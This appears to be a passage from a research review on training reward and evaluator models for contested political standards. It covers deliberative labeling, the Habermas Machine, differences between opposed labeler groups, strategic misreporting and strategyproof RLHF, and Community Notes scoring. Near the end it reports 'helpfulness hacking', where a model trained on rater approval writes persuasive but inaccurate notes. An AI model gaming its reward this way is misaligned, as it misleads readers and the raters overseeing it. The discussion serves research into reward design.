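Chen and Zhang measure ambiguity as the average width of the ranges. Their disagreement score corrects for wide ranges overlapping more by chance. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 1, Ann accepts ratings from 0.2 to 0.4 and Ben accepts 0.3 to 0.7. Half of Ann's range lies inside Ben's. Ben's range covers 40% of the scale, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.4, and Ann's agreement with Ben is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. A quarter of Ben's range lies inside Ann's, which covers 20% of the scale, so his agreement with her is 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05. The disagreement score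 is the average of the two with its sign reversed, −0.075, which means they agree slightly more than expected by chance. Measuring ambiguity and disagreement separately is another way to distinguish indifference from real conflict, and it doesn't require asking anyone the same question twice.

Chen and Zhang tested the method on 50 Wikipedia comments rated for toxicity and 50 pairs of words rated for similarity. Small groups discussed the items in a text chat, and each group had to propose a general guideline for similar cases. New labelers then rated everything again with the guidelines in their instructions. On the 10% of items with the most disagreement, disagreement fell by 22.2% for word pairs but only 11.2% for toxicity. Adding context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% and 25.7% on the most ambiguous items.

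A tenth of 50 is only five items, and items chosen for extreme scores tend to look less extreme when measured again. The experiment partly checks for this, because other labelers rated the same items with added context but no guidelines, and their disagreement did not fall significantly. So the guidelines probably helped, but most of the disagreement remained, especially about toxicity. Chen and Zhang think disputes about toxicity may be harder to resolve. They also suggest that context can create new disputes about what counts as toxic, once people understand what a comment meant.

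Across all 50 items in each task, the guidelines had no significant effect, and average disagreement rose slightly. Some guidelines were too narrow and others too vague. One group proposed that "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic", which is clear but covers few comments. Another proposed that condescending statements are likely to be toxic, but labelers can still disagree about what is condescending.

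### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) had an AI system mediate between people who never spoke to each other. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

About five people each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions. A second model, called a personalized reward model, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the people see only the top drafts. They rank these themselves, write criticisms of the winner, and receive revised statements. The process takes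 about 15 minutes per question.

The second model is an evaluator model for a contested standard. It does roughly what Stray wants a reward model to do, except that it predicts the reactions of individuals instead of sides. Tessler and colleagues trained it on the choices of earlier participants. It was small by 2024 standards, but it worked better than Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was given only a prompt. This is some reason to prefer a model trained on people's judgments over a general chatbot asked to guess them.

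More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The others preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were also longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

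The process also changed opinions. In one set of experiments, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not increase when people only read and rated each other's opinions. Minority opinions received an average of 29% of the weight in the first statements, in proportion to the minority's size, and 36% in the revised statements. A representative sample of 200 people then discussed nine questions over three weeks. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change.

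Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't check facts, so misinformed opinions can produce a misinformed statement. They also screened out questions likely to provoke offensive comments, and these may include some of the questions on which evaluators most need a standard. Even a statement that everyone endorses may be a fair account of how they disagree rather than a view they share. This is helpful for political fairness, because it is close to what Stray asks of a chatbot's reply.

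*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later essay about the system, concedes that people who never meet may not develop the trust and empathy that can come from talking in person. It also warns that a system seeking the approval of very large groups might write short, bland statements, and that the reward model could be less accurate for people who don't write in standard English. For large groups, it proposes dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the tables ten at a time.

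### Conformity and confident speakers

If people change their labels because they don't want to be the odd one out, a deliberated label is worse than a first reaction. Deliberative polls guard against this by surveying participants privately instead of by a show of hands. Chen and Zhang's discussions offered less protection. Nobody could leave until someone had proposed a guideline, so anyone in a hurry had a reason to accept whatever their partner wrote.

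Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, looked for signs of conformity in three online deliberative polls. If everyone simply drifted toward the average, people would stay in the same order from most to least in favor of a proposal. The researchers measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of people who keep their order minus the share who swap. In the 2023 forum on generative AI, the median τ was 0.327 for people who deliberated and 0.385 for a control group who just took the survey twice. That means about 34% of pairs swapped places in the deliberating group, compared with 31% in the control group.

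Goyal and colleagues see the extra swapping as a sign that people really reconsidered their views. The difference is consistent across questions but small, and conformity could also produce it. If one group drifts toward "yes" and another toward "no", many pairs from different groups will swap places even though everyone has conformed to their own group.

The third event, a 2021 poll of 617 people at American colleges and universities, provides some evidence that a discussion group influences its members' opinions. A language model scored 6,232 statements from the discussions as opposing (0), neutral (1) or supporting (2) a proposal. According to *Beyond Polarization*, a group whose average score was one point higher moved about 1.6 points further toward support on the 0–10 scale, after accounting for the group's initial opinions. Among members who said nothing about the proposal, the difference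 was about 1.2 points. The link was stronger when speakers gave examples or anecdotes, but it doesn't prove that the discussion caused the change, because the briefing may have persuaded people before they spoke.

The software limited each speaker to 45 seconds per turn, but an average of 28% of participants said nothing about a given proposal, so those who spoke had more influence on the discussion. This could be a serious problem when the opponents have a stake in the outcome, because a landlord who deals with rent disputes for a living may argue more fluently than a tenant who has never had one.

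Averaging ratings across many small groups reduces the effect of any one group's discussion. If the group someone lands in typically shifts their final rating by 0.8 points up or down, a standard set by a single group would be off by about that much, but the average of 60 groups would be off by only about 0.1 (0.8/√60). This works only if the groups' errors are independent. If landlords argue better in every group, for example, adding groups won't remove the resulting bias.

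The Habermas Machine gives confident speakers no advantage because participants don't talk to each other, though fluent writers may still have one. Participants were somewhat more likely to move toward the majority than away from it. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A developer could put equal numbers from each side in every group, so that there is at least no initial majority to move toward.

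### From a few hundred people to millions of items

Deliberation is expensive. Chen and Zhang paid $20 for an hour that covered ten discussions, or about $2 per person for each item, while an ordinary toxicity label cost them about 70 cents. At that rate, having one liberal and one conservative discuss each of a million replies would cost about $4 million, not counting the time spent matching them up. A full deliberative poll covers far fewer questions, though it gives each one far more attention. The weekend in Dallas produced considered ratings of 47 proposals, whereas an evaluator model has to score replies on every subject that users bring up.

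Having opponents deliberate only about the rules would be cheaper, but Chen and Zhang's guidelines show how much can be lost when other people do the labeling. Those guidelines came from short text chats among crowd workers, so a weekend of deliberation with a good briefing might produce better rules.

Simulating the deliberation would cost even less. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tests this approach against a real deliberative poll from 2017, in which South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers created 498 AI agents from the survey records of real participants and had them debate in groups of six. The agents failed to reproduce either the panel's initial opinions or the way those opinions changed. Debating did not consistently bring the agents closer to the real panel than reasoning alone did.

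The most promising option may be to have people deliberate and then label a few thousand replies, and to train an evaluator to predict those labels. The Habermas Machine's reward model comes closest, but it learned to rank group statements in an experiment. No company appears to have announced a deployed evaluator trained on labels people gave after deliberating, although companies don't always disclose where their labels come from.

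Deliberation also makes labelers less typical of the groups they represent, a problem that better funding can't solve. A weekend with supporters of gun control is meant to change a gun owner's views, so his approval afterwards is weaker evidence that other gun owners will trust an answer. They will read it without the briefing, the experts or the conversation. A developer who wants both considered judgments and evidence of wider trust could let people deliberate about the rules and then show the resulting answers to people who haven't deliberated.

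## Do opposed groups label differently?

Recruiting opposed labelers, such as landlords and tenants, is worth the money only if people on different sides label the same output differently and knowing someone's side helps predict how. Researchers who compared groups have found real differences on some items, a few of them large. But most disagreement between labelers has little to do with sides, and knowing which side a person is on is often a poor way to predict their labels.

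### Disagreements that have no sides

Zhang and colleagues studied both how often and why preferences diverge in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They drew up a list of ten causes from 100 disputed pairs in each dataset, and three of them then tried it on 50 more. The table gives the share of disputed pairs in which each cause played a part. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

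| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Caution about safety | 16% | 0% |
| Claims that the chatbot can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
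| Factual errors and garbled output | 14% | 24% |

Labelers disagreed most often about style. For example, they split over two replies to a user who asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift, one 356 words long and the other 53. Liberals and conservatives have no obvious reason to differ on that. If a developer had a politically balanced panel label ordinary chatbot requests, the labels would mostly measure tastes in length and formatting.

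Political opponents are more likely to disagree about refusals. One prompt asked why Latinos are privileged, and labelers disagreed about which of two refusals handled the premise better. Labelers were choosing between refusals in a fifth of the MultiPref disputes and none of the HelpSteer2 disputes, so the value of opposed labelers depends heavily on the prompts. It makes sense to reserve opposed labelers for prompts about contested issues.

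Some labels may not express any settled view. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of research showing that people readily answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They looked for the same behavior in PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, where people scored how harmful prompts were. When the same person had rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One labeler gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help.

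When Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the least consistent labelers from PluriHarms, the majority's verdict on harm reversed for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of the labelers had rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Part of this difference could be an artifact, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether removing the least consistent labelers would produce a better reward model.

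The most useful result for recruiting is that demographics and ideology explained almost nothing about who was inconsistent. Every side therefore probably includes labelers without a settled view, and they make the sides look more alike than they are. Suppose that among people with real opinions, 80% of landlords and 20% of tenants consider an answer fair. If a third of each group has no opinion and answers at random, the developer will see 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points instead of 60.

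Consistency checks won't detect when labelers understand the question differently. If conservatives take "fair" to mean equal space for both sides and liberals take it to mean accurate, every labeler can still be consistent. The developer will then mistake a disagreement about the word for one about the answers. Interviewing a few labelers from each side about what they took the question to mean would help detect this.

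### The people a comment targets

Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2021), in *Whose Opinions Matter?*, deliberately recruited two contrasting groups to label 1,120 tweets about immigration and Islam from the days around Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union. One group was three volunteers of Muslim background who were migrants or the children of migrants, and the other was a control group of three Western researchers. Both groups labeled every tweet, with the same training and guidelines.

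On hate speech, pairs of migrants agreed at a kappa of 0.52 to 0.66 and pairs of researchers at 0.41 to 0.45, but a migrant and a researcher agreed only at 0.20 to 0.28. All six people agreed that a tweet was hateful only 13 times. The groups split completely on 62 tweets (5.5%), and each time the three migrants saw hate speech and the three researchers saw none. Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023), who used the data in a contest, note in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* that many of these tweets contained hashtags such as #illegals and #rapists. A developer who had hired only the researchers would have recorded all 62 tweets as not hateful.

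The difference between the groups carried over into models trained on their labels. Akhtar and colleagues trained one classifier on the migrants' majority labels and another on the researchers', and the two gave different hate speech labels to 40 of 168 test tweets.

With three people in each group, though, one unusual person can change the result. When the task was to spot stereotypes, one of the researchers agreed with all three migrants more than with either fellow researcher. Dividing the six people by background fit their hate speech labels better than any other division, but there are only ten ways to form two groups of three, so background could fit best by luck as often as one time in ten. The researchers also had experience in linguistic annotation, which might explain some of their restraint. Akhtar and colleagues did not recruit opponents of immigration, so they compared people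 under attack with bystanders rather than with an opposing side.

Larger samples show milder differences. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, analyzed 135,556 labels from 8,472 people on social media posts. For each of 29 traits, such as a particular religion or age group, they compared how people with and without the trait labeled the same posts attacking people who had it. They found significant differences for 16 traits, using a 10% significance threshold instead of the usual 5%. People with the trait saw more hate than others did for ten of these traits and less for six, so a developer can't assume that the people under attack will always be stricter.

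To measure the size of a difference, Giorgi and colleagues considered only the cases where members and outsiders gave different labels:

intensity = (harsher − milder) / (harsher + milder)

Here "harsher" is the number of disagreements in which members gave the more severe label, and "milder" is the number in which they gave the less severe one. The intensity was between −0.25 and 0.25 for most of the 16 traits. If members and outsiders differ on 30 of 100 comparisons and the intensity is 0.25, members give the harsher label about 19 times and the milder one about 11 times, a net difference of about eight labels in 100. The differences were much larger for a few groups, including transgender people, people over a certain age and Mormons.

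Giorgi and colleagues also had a language model relabel every post as if it were the person who had originally labeled it. They compared each trait of the labelers with each trait of the people attacked in the posts, for a total of 1,950 combinations. Human labels differed significantly in 46% of the combinations, but the model's labels did so in only 3%. Even where both differed, the strength and direction of the model's differences did not correspond to those of the humans. They used small models that are now old, and current ones may imitate labelers better, but a developer who wants to simulate the two sides should first test whether the model reproduces the differences between human labelers.

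### Party and ideology

Political party can divide labelers more than membership in the group being discussed. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), Americans used the same guidelines to judge whether comments were positive or negative toward LGBTQ+ people. Democrats and independents agreed with each other more than either group agreed with Republicans. Agreement between LGBTQ+ labelers and everyone else fell between those two levels, at a kappa of 0.449. Models trained on each political group's labels showed the same pattern, with the Republican model agreeing less with the other two than they did with each other.

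These labelers had to judge a comment, but ideology seems to matter much less when people only have to work out what a text means. Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Whose truth is it anyway?* with 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States. Participants read sentences about a party's views on four issues and said whether the party was for or against something, or took no stance. Some saw clear sentences, such as Republicans saying that immigration should be made more difficult, while others saw vague ones, such as Republicans saying that many immigrants are crossing the border. For some participants, the researchers also replaced the party's name with "X".

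When a sentence was clear, participants' political distance from the party made practically no difference to how accurately they read it. When a sentence was vague, distance had a small effect, but in opposite directions in the two countries. In the Netherlands, where the researchers counted only "no stance" as correct, accuracy rose from about 30% among people close to the party to 40% among those furthest away. In the United States, where a looser definition accepted some inferred positions, accuracy fell by about five points with distance. Hiding the party's name improved accuracy on vague sentences by about 15 points but did not reduce the effect of ideology.

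This is encouraging for developers who use written rules. Röttger and colleagues' experiment did not settle whether committed opponents would apply a rule the same way, but in van der Velden and colleagues' study, people with opposing politics at least read clear sentences the same way. However, reporting a party's position is easier than applying a rule one dislikes, and the participants had no reason to slant their answers. Developers could sensibly use any careful labeler to check whether an answer mentions the effect of rent control on new construction, and recruit landlords and tenants only to judge whether the answer is fair.

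### What membership predicts

The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a group's average describes each of its members. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much knowing a labeler's group helps to predict that person's labels. They used about 112,000 toxicity labels by 5,002 people from the same pool that Gordon and colleagues used for jury learning. Their first model had a separate head for each labeler. The second added a layer shared by everyone in the same group, based on gender, age, education or sexual orientation. In the third, they assigned labelers to groups at random.

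None of the three versions was significantly better than the others. For women's labels, the average F1 score was 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random groups. The models had already learned from about 22 labels per person, which may have given them any useful information that group membership would have added. Group membership may be the only information a developer has about a labeler who has not labeled anything yet. Orlikowski and colleagues didn't test political affiliation, and they expect groups to matter more when the posts are about those groups.

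Recruiting by side can change the standard even if membership barely helps to predict individuals' labels. Suppose 60% of conservatives and 40% of liberals call an answer unfair. Guessing each labeler's verdict from their politics will be right only 60% of the time, but a large panel of conservatives will usually reject the answer, and a large panel of liberals will usually accept it. The difference between the averages is what matters for recruiting, while the ecological fallacy applies when a developer treats one conservative as a stand-in for the rest.

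Some disagreement appears not to fit any grouping. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) study comments whose ratings have more than one peak, which they call polarized. For each comment, they look for any group of at least three labelers whose ratings have a single peak. If no such group exists, no division of the labelers, by politics or anything else, can fully explain the polarization. They found many comments with no such group in two datasets, though most comments in those datasets had only five or six labelers.

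For example, suppose five people rate a comment 0, 0, 2, 2 and 4. Any three of them will leave a gap in the ratings, so every possible group has at least two peaks. The cause seems to be a shortage of labelers rather than something about the comment, as Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also suspect. In two other datasets, with roughly 70 to 120 labelers per comment, they could always find a group that fit. That is unsurprising, because among 70 people, three will almost always agree. The result therefore shows a limit on what a developer can learn from five labels per item, but it doesn't show that sides don't exist.

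Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos compared real groups with random groups of the same size to find out which groups matter. Race was significant in three of the four datasets and gender in three. For religion and for views on online toxicity, the effect changed steadily from one end of the scale to the other, as expected if people further apart label more differently. Most of the scores were small, and the highest, for transgender labelers, is based on only 31 cases. The formula as printed also gives scores the opposite sign from the explanation beside it, so their size is more reliable than their direction.

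Members of the same community can also disagree. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women about slurs that some members of each community have reclaimed as terms of solidarity. Labelers completed 21 tasks, each covering 100 posts with one of three slurs, and their answers included whether they would report each post as hate speech. Agreement within each community was low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.21 for the one against women. Agreement on reporting was only slightly higher when labelers were told to assume that the person posting belonged to the community (0.18) than when told to assume an outsider (0.15).

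The posts came with little context and the labelers had no training, so some of the disagreement may have been about what the posts meant. In interviews, though, labelers traced their views to their own families and experiences. Chance and colleagues didn't recruit outsiders, who might have agreed even less. The contrast with the Brexit tweets makes sense, because a Muslim migrant has an obvious reason to object to a tweet calling refugees rapists, while Black Americans have long disagreed about whether anyone should use the slur at all. A developer who reserves half the seats on a jury for Black labelers could therefore fill them all from one side of that disagreement.

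### How many labelers each side needs

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that their estimates of polarization improved little after about 20 labelers per item. If those 20 are split evenly between two sides, the ten on each side are enough to detect only a very large difference on a single item. The table below gives rough numbers for a standard test with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

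| Share calling the answer unfair, side A and side B | Labelers needed per side |
|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 10 |
| 60% and 40% | 100 |
| 55% and 45% | 400 |

Few developers will pay for 400 labelers per side on every answer, so most will have to combine evidence from many answers. But averaging each side's labels across answers can hide the difference between the sides. If conservatives object to an answer about guns and liberals object equally to an answer about abortion, both sides will have the same average. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos warn against pooling labels across items for this reason.

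Comparing pairs of people avoids the problem. The developer counts how often two people on the same side agree about an item and how often two people on opposite sides agree, then averages those rates over all the items. If 80% of one side and 20% of the other call an answer unfair, same-side pairs agree 68% of the time and opposite-side pairs 32%. With 60% and 40%, the rates are 52% and 48%. For two sides of equal size, the difference between the rates is the square of the gap between the proportions of each side that call the answer unfair. A pilot with a few dozen people per side and 100 typical answers would show whether recruiting by side is worth the cost, and for which subjects.

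The number of labelers matters as well as the number of labels. Leonardelli and colleagues describe a dataset of 943 Arabic tweets that a conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman each labeled for sexism. All three agreed on 65% of the tweets. With one person per position, nobody can tell whether the disagreement on the rest reflects politics, gender or the three individuals' habits, and having the same three people label another thousand tweets wouldn't help.

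### Whom to recruit

For political fairness, the best way to group labelers is usually by their position on the issue itself, since the PARETO study found that positions often cut across party lines. A developer can survey labelers about rent control, for example, some days before they see any answers about it, so that the question doesn't put them in a partisan mood. Party is a reasonable substitute when an evaluator has to cover hundreds of subjects or when the answers are about the parties themselves.

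The developer will probably have to look harder for conservatives, because workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a common source of labelers, lean liberal. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) used a preliminary survey to find participants and kept recruiting until it had at least 200 Black and 200 conservative people. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) sought 20 labelers per item and reserved six places each for Democrats, Republicans and independents. It also asked labelers whether people with different politics would find the item offensive. Six people are too few to show much about a group's view of one item, but reserving places ensures that each group is represented.

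Recruiting by demographic group makes the most sense when an output is about that group and outsiders might miss something, as the researchers may have done with the Brexit tweets. The developer still needs enough labelers from the group to show where its members disagree. If the group is divided, as with reclaimed slurs, the developer should recruit from both sides instead of setting a quota for the group as a whole.

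Material stake is the right basis for recruiting labelers when a standard would help some people at others' expense, as a standard for answers about rent control might. There is hardly any evidence on how people with opposed material stakes label. The migrants in the Brexit study come closest, because they had something to lose if hate speech went unnoticed, but the researchers they were compared with had nothing to gain from missing it. The other studies recruited people by party, ideology or identity, or recorded those traits afterwards. None asked two groups with opposed financial interests, such as landlords and tenants, to label the same answers.

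## Will labelers with a stake misreport their judgments?

When a developer recruits landlords and tenants for their stake in rent control, that stake also gives them a reason to exaggerate. Strategic labeling means reporting something other than one's real judgment to influence the result. How much influence it has depends on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many labels into one target.

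Suppose three labelers score an answer's fairness from 0 to 1, and their honest scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. If the developer uses the mean as the target, it is 0.43. The third labeler wants the target to be 0.6, so she reports 1.0 and raises the mean to 0.57. If the developer uses the median, the target is 0.5 whether she reports 0.6 or 1.0. She could move it only by reporting less than 0.5, which would take it further from what she wants. The median removes the reason to lie as long as each labeler has one ideal score and prefers results closer to it.

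There is hardly any direct evidence on how often paid labelers with a stake misreport their judgments. The best evidence comes from proofs about what a strategic labeler could gain, and from studies of Community Notes on X, where people with political motives can volunteer as raters.

### What one labeler can gain

Most reward models learn from comparisons, and a labeler can gain by giving a false one, even though choosing between two replies seems to leave little room to exaggerate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses a result by Siththaranjan and others that ordinary preference training can act like a Borda count, a voting rule that in effect ranks options by how many comparisons they win. Suppose three labelers prefer reply A to B and B to C, while two prefer B to A and A to C. If every labeler judges every pair honestly, A wins eight comparisons, B seven and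 C none. If the two labelers in the minority falsely claim to prefer C to A, A drops to six wins and B comes first, even though most of the panel prefers A to B and everyone thinks C is the worst.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study the problem more generally in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They call a training method strategyproof if no labeler can get a chatbot she likes better by misreporting her preferences, whatever the other labelers do. Each labeler's best strategy is then to label honestly, and she doesn't have to guess how the others will behave.

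They show that existing methods fail this test, using an example with two labelers that fits rent control well. A landlord cares only about how well an answer covers new construction, and a tenant only about how well it covers evictions. A balanced reply scores 0.5 on both, while a one-sided reply scores 0.75 on construction and 0 on evictions. A developer who maximizes total satisfaction picks the balanced reply, which totals 1.0 against 0.75. But if the landlord pretends to dislike coverage of evictions as much as she likes coverage of construction, her reported satisfaction with the balanced reply falls to 0. That reply's total drops to 0.5, so the developer picks the one-sided reply, which still totals 0.75.

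A similar lie works against a method that maximizes the satisfaction of the least satisfied labeler. Maximum equal approval has the same problem, because a side could understate its approval of a compromise so that a reply it prefers wins.

In the worst case, a single strategic labeler can make the resulting chatbot almost arbitrarily bad for everyone else. The proof concerns a method that estimates each labeler's preferences separately and adds them up. Suppose ten labelers slightly prefer reply A, each choosing it 60% of the time. Each has a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.41 in favor of A, for a total of 4.1. An eleventh labeler who picks B 99 times in 100 has a gap of 4.6 in favor of B and outweighs all ten, even if she barely cares. If the developer had pooled the labels first, A would still have won 55% of the comparisons. Modeling each labeler separately, as perspectivists recommend, can therefore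 make exaggeration more powerful, unless the developer limits how strong a preference one person can register.

### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that guaranteeing honest reports can reduce average satisfaction. Without further assumptions, a strategyproof method with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average in the worst case, however much data the developer collects.

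The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. Under that theorem, if a voting rule can produce three or more different winners and no voter can ever gain by lying, the rule must always choose one particular voter's favorite. Suppose that voter is a landlord. Her favorite reply gives the nine other labelers no satisfaction, while her second favorite would satisfy all ten almost completely. The rule has to choose her favorite, so total satisfaction is 1 instead of nearly 10. Most real disagreements are less extreme, so the typical loss could be much smaller.

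The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two possible outcomes, such as keeping a comment or removing it. A simple majority vote is then strategyproof, because nobody can do better than vote for the outcome she wants. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea by proving that two other methods are strategyproof. One is to hold a separate vote on each choice between two replies, and the other is to draw one labeler at random and follow her preferences throughout. The proofs assume that a labeler's satisfaction adds up across cases and depends linearly on known features of the replies.

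Separate votes are strategyproof because they count only which reply a labeler prefers, not how strongly, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. But 60 people with a slight preference will then always beat 40 people with a strong objection. Letting one randomly drawn labeler decide gives the 40 a 40% chance of getting their way, but the developer may end up with a standard that most of the panel dislikes.

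Kleine Buening and colleagues instead propose a four-step method based on the median, which they call Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates).

1. Use each labeler's own labels to estimate how much that person values each feature of a reply.
2. Calculate a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For every feature, take the median value across labelers, allowing for the margins of error.
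4. Choose the chatbot that does best under the least favorable values within those margins. This is the "pessimistic" part.

The method is approximately strategyproof. The most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels per person, so four times as many labels would halve the possible gain. The shortfall from the best possible chatbot has an upper bound that behaves roughly like

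√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

Adding labelers to the panel reduces the first term but increases the second. A developer who doubles the number of labelers needs four times as many labels from each to keep the second term the same.

These guarantees also assume that the chatbot can change each feature without affecting the others. In a short answer it probably can't, because more space for evictions leaves less for construction. Opposed labelers create a more serious problem, because the bound on the shortfall relies on the median being close to the average. Suppose 51 tenants value coverage of evictions at +1 and 49 landlords value it at −1. The average is 0.02, but the median is +1, and if three tenants drop out it becomes −1. Nobody gains by lying, but each side has a strong reason to try to influence who gets recruited.

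Developers could also pay labelers for honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer prediction, in which people's pay depends on how their reports relate to other people's. A well-designed formula can make honesty the best-paid strategy even when nobody knows the right answer. This should discourage laziness, but a bonus of a few cents is unlikely to outweigh a landlord's interest in a city's rent policy.

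### How Community Notes measures agreement

Community Notes is the largest working system that scores agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts on X, and other volunteers rate the notes helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by January 2025 raters had given 126.9 million ratings to 1.85 million notes, and about 8% of the notes had qualified for display. Meta uses the same kind of algorithm, and TikTok and YouTube have similar programs.

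X's algorithm models each rating as

predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

The global mean accounts for how generous raters are in general, and the rater intercept for how generous this rater is. The two factors place the rater and the note on a single line, which the algorithm infers from the ratings and which usually corresponds to political left and right. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side, so it accounts for support that comes from a shared viewpoint. The note intercept captures the remaining support and serves as the note's bridging score.

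To see the effect, leave out the first two terms and also regularization, a penalty on large values that keeps estimates stable when there are few ratings. Suppose 90 raters at +1 rate a note 1, and 10 raters at −1 rate it 0. The formula has to satisfy

note intercept + note factor = 1
note intercept − note factor = 0

so both are 0.5. The note's mean rating is 0.9, but its bridging score is only 0.5. If both sides give another note an average of 0.8, its factor is 0 and its bridging score is 0.8. The second note ranks higher although its mean is lower.

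In the full model, X shows a note if the note's intercept reaches 0.40. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) still used that threshold in November 2026. The 0.5 in the example isn't comparable with 0.40 because the full model subtracts general generosity first.

When the two sides are equally far from the center, as here, the intercept is the average of the two sides' averages. The ten raters on the left of the line together have as much influence as the ninety on the right, so each rater on the left has nine times as much influence as each rater on the right. Strategic rating is therefore most effective for people who belong to the smaller side, or seem to.

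The score also doesn't require equal approval. A note that one side rates 1.0 and the other rates 0.6 scores 0.8, the same as the note both sides like equally. X therefore adds other checks, including a minimum of four "helpful" ratings from each side.

### Training models on the ratings

Shortly after Stray proposed a reward model that predicts each side's approval, Li, De and colleagues (2025), including several members of X's team, suggested a similar one for Community Notes in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback. The reward model would predict how different types of raters would rate a draft note. The developer would calculate the note intercept from the predicted ratings and train a language model to write notes with higher intercepts. People would still rate the finished notes and decide which ones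 X shows.

Li and colleagues warn that a model trained this way might learn "helpfulness hacking", writing persuasive notes that raters like but that aren't accurate. It might also settle on a bland style that offends nobody, so they suggest rewarding new ways of framing a note as well as high scores. (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for a different method, which learns from citations and doesn't look for agreement between opponents.)

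X has since built a system with some of these elements. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI program called the Community Writer produced 52% of the notes X showed in June 2026. For each post, the company's ordinary Grok model and CN Grok, a version with extra training on Community Notes data, each write up to three drafts. A small evaluator model called ClaimOpinion then picks the best draft from each model.

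X trained ClaimOpinion to predict the tags that raters attach to a note and whether the note reaches helpful status. So an evaluator model that learned partly from agreement between opponents is already in daily use. But Li and colleagues proposed predicting each type of rater's response, whereas ClaimOpinion predicts the final outcome, which doesn't show which side would object to a note.

Raters generally seem to like AI-written notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* finds that 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes reached helpful status in the seven months to March 2026. On politics, the figures were 15.8% and 5.7%. AI writers can choose posts on which a note is likely to succeed, which may explain part of the gap. In a field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated AI notes higher than human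 notes. Both studies measure what raters approved of, so they can't rule out helpfulness hacking.

### How few dishonest raters it takes

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. They set each note's true helpfulness, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes. Some simulated raters gave low ratings to notes they recognized as helpful.

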